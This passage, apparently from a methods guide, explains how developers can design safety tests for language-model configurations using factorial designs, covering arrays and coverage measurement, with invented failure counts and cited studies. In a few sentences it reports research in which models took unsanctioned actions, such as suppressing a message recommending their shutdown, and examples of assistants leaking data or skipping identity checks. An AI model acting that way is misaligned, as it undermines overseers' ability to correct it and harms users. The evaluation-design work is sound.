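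### How many trials an interaction needs

If each of the four configurations in a two-by-two table gets *n* trials, each measured rate has variance σ²/*n*, where σ² = *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a single trial, assumed to be roughly equal in all four. The main effect is half the sum of two differences, so its variance is ¼ × 4σ²/*n* = σ²/*n*. The interaction is one difference minus the other, without the half, so its variance is 4σ²/*n*.

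The standard error of an interaction is therefore twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many trials. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, detecting it takes sixteen times as many. Yates's version has the same standard error as a main effect, but this saves no trials because the quantity to detect is also halved.

In the shop's table, the main effect of tools and the interaction are each 2 points. The developer needs about 560 trials in each configuration, or 2,300 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the main effect at the 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting the interaction, it needs about 2,260 in each, or 9,000 in total.

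With only 300 trials per configuration, the expected failure counts would be 3, 6, 9 and 18, and the 95% interval for the interaction would run from about −2 to +6 points. On the odds scale, the combined rate could be between a fifth of the prediction and five times the prediction. A developer that found the interaction "not significant" would therefore have little evidence that the effects add.

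A grid with more factors makes better use of its trials. In the reduced example with 32 configurations and 9,600 trials, the other three factors vary within each combination of tools and long context, so each combination gets 2,400 trials. That is enough to detect an interaction of this size if the average rates are similar. The same trials can be used to test all ten pairs of factors. However, if no factors interact and the tests are independent, testing ten pairs at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Fractional factorial designs can estimate chosen interactions with fewer configurations. Running the same test cases in every configuration also usually reduces noise, because a case that is hard in one configuration tends to be hard in the others.

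### Whether to assume that effects add

Medical researchers have disagreed for decades about when to use factorial trials. Walwyn and colleagues describe one school that runs them only when it expects no interaction, because then a single group of patients can answer two questions. A trial of 17,187 heart attack patients tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug this way, and the effects on deaths appeared to be additive. The other school uses factorial designs partly to measure interactions. It follows the statistician Fisher, who argued that experimenters usually have no grounds for assuming that factors act independently. Walwyn and colleagues conclude that researchers should decide what they want to estimate before choosing a design.

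A developer that wants to know about untested configurations is closer to Fisher's position. It has little theory about which parts of a prompt or scaffold act independently, and the experiments above found effects that changed size or direction with the model. It should therefore be especially reluctant to assume that a configuration will have the same effect on one model as on another.

Additivity is still a reasonable working assumption for deciding what to test next. When failures are rare and both factors raise the rate, the log-odds version is more cautious, predicting 5.9% in the shop's example instead of 4%. But assuming additivity isn't a safe way to approve an untested combination, because a gate can make two factors dangerous together even if each looks harmless alone. Tests that change one factor at a time will miss any failure that needs two.

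Large interactions take far fewer trials to find than small ones. The hidden document would leak in 0.1% of trials if the effects added, but the real rate is 20%, so 20 trials with retrieval on and the document present have a 99% chance of producing at least one leak. The developer can run that many for every pair of factors where it can think of a way for one to switch on the other, and reserve the thousands of trials that a 2-point interaction requires for combinations that many customers use.

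## Screening many factors with fractional factorial designs

One way to find out which factors matter is to change one at a time. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared results on a money-transfer task with and without tools that could make the transfer. The prompts and safety policies were the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from the tools. This method works well for one factor, but with five or more, a fractional factorial design provides more information from the same number of trials. It changes several factors at once, in a planned subset of the configurations.

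### What one-at-a-time testing wastes

Suppose the developer in the reduced example has 3,200 trials, and the failure rate is around 2%. One-at-a-time testing needs six configurations, the bare model and five with a single factor switched on, so each gets 533 trials. The effect of tools is the difference between two of these configurations, and its standard error is

√(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 533) ≈ 0.86 percentage points.

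The other 2,100 or so trials provide no information about tools. All five comparisons use the bare model, but giving it extra trials lowers the standard error only to about 0.80.

Now suppose the developer tests 16 configurations with 200 trials each. Each factor is on in eight of them and off in the other eight, with the other factors balanced between the two groups. The comparison for tools now uses all the trials, 1,600 on each side, and its standard error is

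√(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,600) ≈ 0.50 points.

The same 3,200 trials give equally precise estimates for the other four factors. One-at-a-time testing would need 9,600 trials to match this.

One-at-a-time testing also measures each effect in only one setting, so it misses interactions such as the one between tools and long context.

### Building the 16 configurations

The developer can build this design in three steps:

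1. Code each factor as −1 when it is off and +1 when it is on.
2. List all 16 combinations of the first four factors.
3. In each row, set the fifth factor to the product of the other four.

For example, with the operator prompt off, tools on, and retrieval and memory off, the product is (−1)(+1)(−1)(−1) = −1, so long context is off. This design is a half fraction because it contains 16 of the 32 configurations. Statisticians also call it a 16-run design, where a run is one configuration with all its trials. The failure counts below are invented.

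| Run | Operator prompt (A) | Tools (B) | Retrieval (C) | Memory (D) | Long context (E = ABCD) | Failures in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | 1 |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | 3 |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | − | 6 |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | 11 |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | − | 0 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | 4 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | + | 6 |
| 8 | + | + | + | − | − | 2 |
| 9 | − | − | − | + | − | 4 |
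| 10 | + | − | − | + | + | 0 |
| 11 | − | + | − | + | + | 8 |
| 12 | + | + | − | + | − | 5 |
| 13 | − | − | + | + | + | 3 |
| 14 | + | − | + | + | − | 1 |
| 15 | − | + | + | + | − | 3 |
| 16 | + | + | + | + | + | 7 |

The eight rows with tools contain 48 failures in 1,600 trials, and the eight without tools contain 16 failures in 1,600 trials. The main effect of tools is therefore 3% − 1% = 2 percentage points.

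To estimate the interaction between tools and long context, the developer groups the same rows into four sets of 800 trials.

| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Tools off | 8 failures (1%) | 8 failures (1%) |
| Tools on | 16 failures (2%) | 32 failures (4%) |

The interaction is (4 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 2 points.

The main effect of tools is about four standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The interaction is only two standard errors from zero, with a standard error of 1 point. Among fifteen estimates (five main effects and ten pairwise interactions), one that far from zero could easily occur by chance. The developer should run fresh trials before acting on the interaction.

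### Aliasing and resolution

Testing half the configurations makes some effects impossible to separate. Since E = ABCD, and any column multiplied by itself is a column of +1s (written I), multiplying both sides by E gives

I = ABCDE.

This is the design's defining relation, and every alias follows from it. Multiplying both sides by B gives B = ACDE, so the tools column is identical to the column for the interaction among the other four factors. The estimate of 2 points is therefore the effect of tools plus that four-factor interaction. Likewise, BE = ACD, so the estimated interaction between tools and long context includes the three-factor interaction of operator prompt, retrieval and memory. Running more trials of the same configurations would not separate these effects.

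A design's resolution describes how serious its aliasing is. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) reviews the three resolution classes that matter most here.

| Resolution | What the estimate of a main effect can include | What the estimate of a pairwise interaction can include |
|---|---|---|
| III | Pairwise interactions | Main effects |
| IV | Three-factor interactions | Other pairwise interactions |
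| V | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions |

The half fraction above has resolution V. A developer could use only eight configurations, with resolution III, by setting memory to the product of tools and long context, and retrieval to the product of operator prompt and tools. Memory is then on whenever tools and long context are both on or both off. Suppose memory has no effect and the four rates in the small table are the true ones. The average failure rate is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5% with memory on and (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5% with memory off. The developer would attribute to memory a one-percentage-point rise that comes entirely from tools and long context.

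Interactions between parts of a prompt can be large enough to make this a serious problem. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested every combination of neutral and security-oriented system and user prompts, and measured recall, the share of cases a model should flag that it does flag. With a neutral system prompt, the security-oriented user prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall from 52.8% to 67.4%. With a security-oriented system prompt, it lowered recall from 98.5% to 85.7%. The user prompt's main effect was only 0.9 points, so a developer that looked only at main effects would have dropped it from its list of factors. The interaction, the difference between the two changes in recall, was −27.4 points. In a resolution III design, a third factor that shared a column with this interaction would appear to lower recall by 13.7 points even if it had no effect.

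The standard error of a main effect depends on the total number of trials, so using fewer configurations doesn't make the estimates more precise. The full grid of 32 configurations with 100 trials each also gives a standard error of 0.50 points and has no aliases. If a program can switch all five factors, the developer should run all 32. A fraction is worthwhile when each configuration takes work to build and check, or when there are more factors. For example, eight on/off factors have 256 combinations, and a resolution V fraction needs 64 of them.

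### Choosing another design

Plackett-Burman designs suit a first look at many factors when configurations take a lot of work to set up, for instance when engineers have to build each scaffold. The 12-run version handles up to 11 on/off factors. It separates the main effects from each other, but each estimate includes a third of every pairwise interaction that doesn't involve that factor. With 11 factors, there are 45 such interactions for each estimate, and a single real interaction slightly distorts nine of the estimates.

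A developer that doubts the result of a small design can add a foldover, which repeats the design with every setting reversed. In the reversed half of the eight-run example, memory is on when exactly one of tools and long context is on. Memory's false effect in this half is −1 point, so it averages to zero over both halves. Some pairwise interactions are still aliased with each other.

The developer can also add a foldover to a one-at-a-time test by including the configuration with all five factors on and the five configurations with a single factor off. If adding tools to the bare model raises the failure rate by 1 point, but removing them from the complete system lowers it by 3, tools must interact with at least one other factor, although the test doesn't show which. With 3,200 trials in total, the standard error of a factor's average effect is still 0.86 points.

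For numerical factors such as context length, a definitive screening design uses a low, a middle and a high value. It generally needs 2*d* + 1 runs for *d* factors, or 13 for six. The middle value can reveal a failure rate that peaks at a medium length, and pairwise interactions don't distort the estimates of the main effects. Memory that can only be on or off has no middle value, so it doesn't fit the basic version of the design.

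The full grid has factors with between two and six levels, as well as combinations that can't exist. A D-optimal design can handle both. The developer writes down the effects it wants to estimate, and a program searches the possible configurations for a set that makes

det(*X*ᵀ*X*)

as large as it can. *X* has one row per chosen configuration and one column per effect, and a larger determinant means less joint uncertainty about the effects. After excluding impossible pairings of tools and scaffolds, the grid needs at least 25 configurations to estimate the average and all main effects, and at least 266 to include every pairwise interaction. With 9,600 trials, 266 configurations would get 36 trials each.

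All these designs estimate effects. Covering arrays, which Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, contrasts with classical designs, are for finding faults.

### When the assumptions fail

Screening with a small fraction assumes that only a few factors have a substantial effect and that interactions among three or more factors are small. Woods and Lewis cite substantial evidence from physical experiments that simpler effects tend to matter more. That is weak evidence about language models, where a failure may occur only when several conditions hold at once.

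Suppose the shop's assistant leaks data in 40% of trials when tools, retrieval and memory are all on, and never otherwise. In the half fraction, only runs 15 and 16 meet these conditions. The analysis gives a 10-point main effect for each of the three factors and a 20-point interaction for each pair. It also gives a 20-point interaction between the operator prompt and long context, although neither affects leaks. This happens because their interaction, AE, is an alias of BCD, the three-way interaction between tools, retrieval and memory.

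The developer can catch this by reading the table of failures first, since all the failures are in two rows. It can also test a few configurations from the omitted half. For example, the fitted effects predict a 10% failure rate when only the operator prompt and long context are on, but 200 trials of that configuration would produce no failures. When most of the fifteen estimates are large, the assumption that few factors matter is probably wrong, and the developer needs a larger design.

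A small estimate can also be misleading, because two aliased effects with opposite signs can cancel. A factor that appears to have no effect may therefore still matter in some configurations.

### Rare failures and reused test cases

Safety tests usually produce yes-or-no results, and often very few failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, 3,200 trials would produce about three failures, too few to estimate the effects of five factors under any design.

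Configurations with no failures also complicate logistic regression, the usual way to estimate effects on the log-odds scale. Fitting an average, five main effects and ten interactions to the 16 runs above requires estimating 16 numbers from 16 failure rates. Two of those rates are zero, and the log-odds of zero is minus infinity, so some of the estimates have no finite value. Firth's penalised logistic regression keeps them finite, in this case by adding the equivalent of half a failure and half a success to every configuration. This turns 0 out of 200 into 0.5 out of 201, or about 0.25%. But the penalty adds no information, and with so few failures it can strongly influence the result.

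Another remedy is to score severity instead of counting failures. A grader might rate each reply from 0 to 10 according to how much private information it reveals, so that near misses count too. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, an effect estimated from 3,200 trials has a standard error of about 0.07 points. But a factor may make small slips more common without affecting serious leaks, so the developer should check on harder cases that scores and failure rates rise and fall together.

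Harder test cases produce more failures, but writing them can bias the comparison between configurations. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI measured how often models took unsanctioned actions, such as suppressing a message that recommended shutting them down. Their first tests typically produced no such actions, so they changed the tests to provoke them. They warn that if researchers adjust a scenario until the model misbehaves in one configuration, any change to that configuration will tend to reduce misbehaviour. To reduce this bias, they tested their adjustments on randomly chosen configurations and models.

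Reusing test cases across configurations makes comparisons fairer, but the trials are no longer independent. Suppose the 200 trials in each run are 100 test cases, each tried twice, and all 64 failures come from eight of those cases. On each of the eight, the assistant fails in 6 of 16 trials with tools and 2 of 16 without. The effect of tools is still 2 points on average. To account for clustering by test case, the developer calculates the effect separately for each case and uses the variation across all 100 cases to estimate the standard error. This gives 0.68 points instead of 0.50, so the effect is about three standard errors from zero instead of four. Adding new cases would reduce the standard error more than repeating the old ones.

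### Three demonstrations outside safety

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used a D-optimal design to study systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. They estimated that testing all 30,720 combinations of their eight factors would cost about $600,000 in model calls. They chose 242 combinations, slightly more than the 232 parameters in a statistical model with an average, all main effects and all pairwise interactions.

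Levy and colleagues ran only 167 of the planned configurations. They dropped 63 after a separate test found no benefit from one way of enriching the documents, and another 12 failed. Even without that option, estimating the full set of effects requires 212 parameters, more than 167 configurations can determine. They could therefore examine interactions one pair at a time, but not all 28 pairs together as planned. They also retracted one result because their analysis had treated repeated measurements as independent. A developer using a design with little slack should plan extra configurations in case some fail.

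The study still found strong signs that gains don't simply add. Adding the three largest separate improvements in retrieval quality gives a predicted gain of 47%, but the system that included all three gained 17%. Interactions may not explain the whole shortfall, because choosing the three largest gains probably made the prediction too high and the system also contained other changes. For faithfulness, the extent to which the documents support the answer, adding the separate gains gives 28%, and the best system gained 32%. A developer that had measured only faithfulness might have concluded that gains add.

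*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) uses the same kind of half fraction as the shop example. Sengupta trained small language models with 16 combinations of five design changes, twice each with different random seeds, and measured their prediction error. Adding specialised "expert" layers helped most, lowering the error by 0.098 on average.

The results for a fifth change, an attention gate, show the weakness of one-at-a-time testing. On its own, the gate lowered the baseline model's error by 0.019. Across the 16 combinations, it raised the error by 0.002 on average, which is within the noise. The half fraction omits the configuration with the other four changes and no gate, so the experiment didn't directly test whether removing the gate from the model with all five changes would help.

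With only one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, using a method that assumes most effects are zero. Many were not zero, so the estimate was about six times too high and hid a smaller improvement that the repeated runs revealed. Safety tests run hundreds of trials in each configuration, so they can measure the noise directly.

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) also confirms a screen before relying on it. The study applied the half fraction to five training settings, repeated it with five seeds, and examined interactions in a separate follow-up. One setting seemed to matter in a two-minute pilot but had no clear effect in repeated runs of five and ten minutes. Most of the other effects also shrank with longer training, so noise may not be the only reason this one disappeared.

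### Use in safety testing

No published study seems to use a fractional factorial design to test the safety of a deployed model. Safety researchers more often change one factor or test every combination of a few. For example, *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) crossed three ways of organising a group of agents with two alignment conditions, and ran the main discussion task 25 times in each of the six combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), which is not about safety, needed 144 runs to cross six factors with two or three levels each, even with only one run per combination.

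The AISI study comes closest. Its 12 factors have about 7.4 million combinations. Järviniemi and colleagues drew the value of each factor at random and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments. Random draws leave the factors nearly balanced in a large sample, without the fixed aliases of a planned fraction. They then fitted

log-odds of misbehaviour = *b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂),

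where *b* is a baseline and each *c* is the effect of one factor's value. Instructions to pursue a goal, conflicts between that goal and what people wanted, instructions against misbehaviour and instructions about acting independently had the largest effects. The equation has no interaction terms, so a factor that raised misbehaviour in some settings and lowered it in others could appear to have little effect.

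Drawing settings at random suits anything a program can change between trials, such as the system prompt, memory or context length. It is impractical for scaffolds and tool sets that engineers must build and check individually. A developer with both kinds of factor can use a fractional design to choose which scaffolds and tool sets to build, and draw the other settings at random for each trial.

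## Covering every pair or triple of settings with covering arrays

A covering array of strength *t* is a list of configurations in which every combination of levels of any *t* factors appears at least once. A strength-2 array contains every pair of settings, such as memory on with a long context, and a strength-3 array contains every triple. Unlike a fractional factorial design, a covering array is meant for finding failures that occur only with a particular combination of settings, and it needs few configurations.

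Four configurations cover every pair of settings for three on/off factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this array. The labels here come from the reduced example.

| Configuration | Tools | Retrieval | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
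| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. But the array leaves out four of the eight possible configurations, including the one with everything on. If the shop's assistant leaks data only when tools, retrieval and memory are all on, these four tests will miss it.

Covering arrays save more tests as the number of factors grows. A panel of 34 switches has about 17 billion settings, but according to the handbook, 33 tests cover every triple and 85 cover every combination of four. So few tests are enough because each one covers 5,984 triples. For *n* factors with *v* levels each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of *t* factors grows roughly in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*. Adding levels to every factor therefore requires many more tests, but adding a factor requires few, so a developer unsure whether a factor matters can usually include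 it.

### Generating an array

NIST's free program ACTS builds arrays with a method called IPOG, short for in-parameter-order-general. Ministry of Testing's *Software Testers Unite* credits it to researchers at NIST, the University of Texas at Arlington and George Mason University. Sarkar and Colbourn (2018), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, describe this family of methods as adding one column at a time and then whatever rows are still needed:

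1. List every combination of the first *t* factors.
2. Add the next factor, choosing its level in each existing row to cover as many new combinations as possible.
3. Add rows for the combinations that are still missing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list includes every factor.

Suppose the developer adds long context to the array above, which creates 12 new pairs to cover. Setting long context to off, on, on, off in the four rows covers ten of them. The missing pairs are memory on with a short context and memory off with a long one. No row can contain both, so the list needs two more rows, for a total of six.

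Setting long context to off, on, on and on in the four existing rows covers only nine of the twelve new pairs. The three missing pairs are a short context with tools, retrieval or memory switched on, and one extra row covers them all, for a total of five rows. A generator that picks the values covering the most new pairs at each step can therefore produce a longer list than necessary.

If some combinations of settings are impossible, deleting the rows that contain them also removes the other pairs in those rows. The developer should instead give the generator rules that forbid these combinations, so that it covers all the allowed pairs without using the forbidden ones. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that forbidding some pairs makes finding the shortest list NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Generators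 therefore usually produce a reasonably short list rather than the shortest one.

The developer should also check the finished list for missing combinations. The handbook's example has five platform components and a rule that Internet Explorer runs only on Windows XP. Its printed list of nine configurations omits two allowed pairs, Red Hat Linux with an AMD processor and Red Hat Linux with the Sybase database. Covering every allowed pair takes at least ten configurations. Windows XP needs four, three to pair Internet Explorer with each database and one for Firefox, and the other two operating systems need three each, one per database.

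### At least 30 configurations for pairs and 150 for triples

The factors with the most levels on the full grid are system prompt type, with six, and tool set and language, with five each. System prompt type and tool set have 30 combinations, and each configuration contains only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 30 configurations. By the same reasoning, covering all triples takes at least 6 × 5 × 5 = 150. The actual minimums may be higher because the combinations involving other factors may not all fit into that many configurations.

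The handbook's Android example shows how far a generated list can exceed the bound. It has nine phone settings with three to five levels each, for a total of 172,800 configurations.

| Settings covered together | Grid, lower bound | Android, lower bound | Android, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 29 |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 137 |
| 4 | 600 | 400 | 625 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 2,532 |
| 6 | 7,200 | 6,400 | 9,168 |

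If the grid needed the same proportion of extra rows, it would take about 35 configurations to cover every pair and 205 to cover every triple. This is a rough guess, and the developer would have to run a generator to get the real sizes.

Excluding the impossible pairings of tools and scaffolds raises the minimum number of configurations, even though it removes a quarter of the grid. The single-call scaffold can only run without tools, and covering it with all six prompt types takes six configurations. Covering the no-tools setting with the critic loop and with the cooperating agents takes two more. Covering the other four tool sets with every prompt type takes another 24, so the total is at least 32. The same reasoning gives at least 162 for triples.

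### How many conditions software failures needed

Covering pairs or triples makes sense only if few failures need more conditions than that. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) used 329 error reports from a NASA system that stores and analyses scientific data to count how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when set to both high power and 20 minutes, the count is two.

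They compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 handbook adds studies of network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The figures below are the percentages of failures that needed at most the given number of conditions.

| System | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
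| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Testing all pairs could have triggered between 53% and 97% of these failures, and testing all triples between 74% and 99%. No failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that later work on thousands of failure reports found the same limit for all, or nearly all, failures. But NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* notes that covering four to six conditions doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

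The data have several limitations. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* notes that researchers planted the collision-avoidance errors, so these did not occur naturally. Some browser and server reports were ambiguous, so the highest counts may be overestimates.

More seriously, the studies could count only failures that somebody had noticed and diagnosed. A failure that occurs only when eight conditions combine may go unreported for years. The handbook suggests that testing and use remove the simpler faults first, so the remaining faults may need more conditions to trigger them.

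The 2004 study also warns that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. Many agents fit this description. For example, an assistant could check a customer's identity before paying a refund, or pay first and check afterwards, using the same tools in both cases.

A plausible reason why software failures need few conditions is that programs choose what to do at branches, such as "if the amount is over 300", and most branches depend on few variables. Of 7,685 branch conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 94% at most two. A language model has no such branch for each combination of prompt, documents and tool results, because all of that text enters the same calculation. The evidence therefore applies better to the scaffold and the operator's tools, which are ordinary programs, than to the model itself.

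### Failures that occur in only some trials

Software usually fails every time the trigger is present, so one test of each configuration is enough. A model may fail in only some trials. If a pair of settings causes a failure with probability *q*, and the failure never happens otherwise, the chance of seeing it at least once in *m* independent trials is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

If a pair of settings causes failures 1% of the time, one trial has a 1% chance of finding the problem and 300 trials have a 95% chance. Testing a covering array therefore takes many more trials when failures are rare. The table assumes that there are covering arrays of the shortest conceivable lengths, 30 and 150 configurations.

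| How often the combination causes a failure | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing one | Total for all pairs | Total for all triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 1 | 30 | 150 |
| 20% | 14 | 420 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 300 | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 90,000 | 450,000 |

With 9,600 trials, the developer can run 320 in each of 30 configurations and will probably find any pair of settings that causes failures at least 1% of the time. If the developer spreads the same trials over 150 configurations, each triple may get as few as 64, which is only enough to reliably detect failure rates of about 4.6% or more.

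When a pair of settings appears in several rows, its trials can be split among them. In a list of 30 rows, each combination of memory and sampling setting appears in five rows on average, so 60 trials per row would give each combination an average of 300. But each row also contains a combination of prompt type and tool set that appears in no other row, so every row needs the full 300 trials.

The shortest list of configurations doesn't always need the fewest trials, as the reduced example shows. Serra and colleagues show that six configurations cover every pair of settings for up to ten on/off factors. But some pairs appear in only one of the six rows, so each row needs 300 trials, for a total of 1,800. The half fraction from the previous section has 16 rows, and every pair appears in four of them, so it needs only 75 trials per row, or 1,200 in total. It also covers every triple twice and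 every combination of four settings once.

For the same reason, a covering array loses much of its advantage over random selection. With ten factors of four levels each, the handbook says a covering array needs 151 tests to cover all triples, while random selection needs more than 900. That reduction matters when one test per triple is enough. But if the developer draws a new configuration from the full grid for each of its 9,600 trials, each combination of prompt type and tool set gets about 320 trials anyway, with many different settings of the other factors.

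A covering array therefore reduces the number of configurations needed, but not the number of trials. It is worth using when engineers have to build each configuration by hand, or when the developer expects a bad combination to fail often. If a program can change all the settings between trials, choosing settings at random works about as well.

These calculations also assume that the behaviour never occurs without the pair. If the assistant already fails in 1% of trials everywhere, a single failure does not show that a particular pair caused it. The developer then has to compare failure rates, which takes many more trials.

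### Masked failures

A list can include a dangerous pair and still miss the failure because another setting in the same row hides it. The handbook gives the example of a short program that checks *c* and *d* only if *a* and *b* are not both true. If all four conditions are true, the program never reaches the instructions for *c* and *d*, so a mistake in them has no effect. The failure seems to need only two conditions, *c* and *d*, but it also needs a third, which is that either *a* or *b* is false.

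Suppose the shop's assistant often skips the identity check when it has a payment tool and a long context. If the only row with both settings also has a strict system prompt under which the assistant refuses every refund, that row will pass. Adding some legitimate refund requests to each row would show that the assistant was refusing those too.

Repeating each pair with different settings of the other factors also reduces the risk. The general definition of a covering array sets a minimum number of rows, λ, in which each combination must appear. Raising λ doesn't guarantee that the other settings vary, because every row with the pair could still have the strict prompt. A list that covers all triples makes them vary, since each pair must appear with every level of every other factor. The payment tool and a long context would then appear together under all six prompt types, so a strict prompt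 of one type could not hide the failure in every row with that pair. On the full grid, such a list puts each pair in at least five rows, so 60 trials per row still give each pair at least 300. The list needs at least 150 configurations, but the total can still be as low as 9,000 trials.

### Finding the combination responsible

When a configuration fails, the developer has to work out which of its settings are responsible, and a configuration on the full grid contains 28 pairs of settings. If the software behaves the same way every time, the developer can use the handbook's elimination rule, which is to list the combinations in the failing tests and cross out any that also appear in a passing test.

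If only configuration 4 fails in the four-row array at the start of this section, no single setting can be the cause, because configuration 3 passes with tools on, and retrieval on and memory off also appear in passing rows. The possible causes are then three pairs (tools with retrieval, tools on with memory off, and retrieval on with memory off) and the combination of all three settings. Retesting configuration 4 with memory on would narrow these down. If the assistant still fails, the likely cause is tools with retrieval.

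The rule can give the wrong answer for a model. Suppose a pair causes failures in 1% of trials and appears in a row with 100 trials. There is a 37% chance that the row shows no failures, and the developer would then cross out the pair responsible.

A slower method is to start from the failing configuration and change one factor at a time to a level that has passed elsewhere. If the original configuration fails 20% of the time, the developer needs about 14 trials after each change to notice that the failures have stopped, or 112 trials for all eight factors. If it fails 1% of the time, the developer needs about 300 trials per change, or 2,400 in total. Even then, if two factors are responsible, there is about a one in four chance that the trials for at least one of the other six will have no failures by luck, so the developer should repeat the trials for any factor that seems to matter.

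### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

A developer that already has a test suite can check which combinations of settings it contains. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei note in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that this works for any suite, however the testers built it. The basic measure is the share of possible *t*-way combinations that appear in at least one test.

*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives an example of a small test suite for four on/off factors. The suite covers 19 of the 24 possible pairs of settings, or 79%. The paper also reports coverage separately for each pair of factors. Of the six pairs of factors, two are tested in all four combinations of settings, three in three combinations, and one in only two. The developer can see from this that the last pair has the lowest coverage, 50%, and add tests there.

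An overall coverage percentage can hide a systematic gap. In the reduced example, the six configurations of one-at-a-time testing cover 30 of the 40 pairs, or 75%, but never have two factors on together. The ten missing pairs are those with both factors on, which are the most likely to reveal an interaction between added features.

When testing a model, the developer should also count the trials for each pair. A pair counts as covered after a single trial, but one trial has a 99% chance of missing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. A more useful figure would be the share of pairs with at least 300 trials.

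NIST and Virginia Tech are adapting these methods to machine learning. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes a joint project that teaches the methods to researchers and practitioners. Much of the work concerns data, because a model's behaviour depends on its training data. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024) review uses of combinatorial coverage throughout the life of a machine-learning system. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, consider how often combinations occur in the data as well as whether they occur.

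In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman (2025) apply combinatorial testing to a model's operating envelope (the conditions under which it works as intended) and to recognising when the model leaves it. A developer could do something similar for configurations by listing the pairs of settings that occur in operators' products but in none of its own tests. The download page for NIST's project, *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2024), lists no tools so far, only the slides from a 2025 short course.

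### An audit of tool-call safety tests

A test suite can include all the tools and still miss dangerous ways of using them. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in three safety benchmarks for agents. Its system, SafeAudit, uses a language model to list plausible sequences of tool calls and ways they could go wrong, then turns them into test cases with different users and circumstances. SafeAudit doesn't measure *t*-way coverage.

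To decide whether a benchmark already covered a generated case, they extracted a short safety rule from each of the benchmark's test cases and reduced these rules to a compact set. They added the rules one by one to the agent's system prompt, and after each addition removed every generated case the agent now handled safely. The uncovered rate is the share of generated cases that remained unsafe after the last rule.

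Chen and colleagues generated 500 cases for each of 12 environments and tested three models. In one benchmark's health environment, 69.6% of these cases remained unsafe for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 20.2% of cases that a language model wrote directly, without first listing tool-call sequences. In one failure, the agent replied to the correct invoice email but took the payment link from a different thread. Recording which tools each test uses would not reveal a failure like this.

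The paper's main claim is that the benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe patterns. The average across its main results is about 31%, but 17 of the 36 combinations of model and environment are below 20%. In separate tests of GPT-5 in five environments, between 6.6% and 13.4% of cases were uncovered. The automatic judge was 91.5% accurate in an earlier evaluation, so its mistakes could explain part of these low rates.

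A case can also remain unsafe because the model ignores a rule, even if the benchmark tested that problem. The benchmark would then look less complete than it is.

Random variation has the opposite effect, because the procedure removes a case as soon as the agent handles it safely once. If an agent fails a case 80% of the time and none of the ten rules changes that, the case has only an 11% chance of remaining after all ten rounds. The audit is likely, then, to miss many failures that happen only some of the time. Running each case several times after each rule, and removing it only if the failure rate clearly falls, would reduce this problem but take many more trials.

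## Searching for configurations that fail

A covering array or a factorial design fixes the list of configurations before the first trial. In an adaptive search, the developer uses the results so far to decide which configuration to test next. If the shop's assistant leaks data unusually often with tools and a long context, the developer next tests other configurations that share those settings. This can save many trials when dangerous configurations resemble each other.

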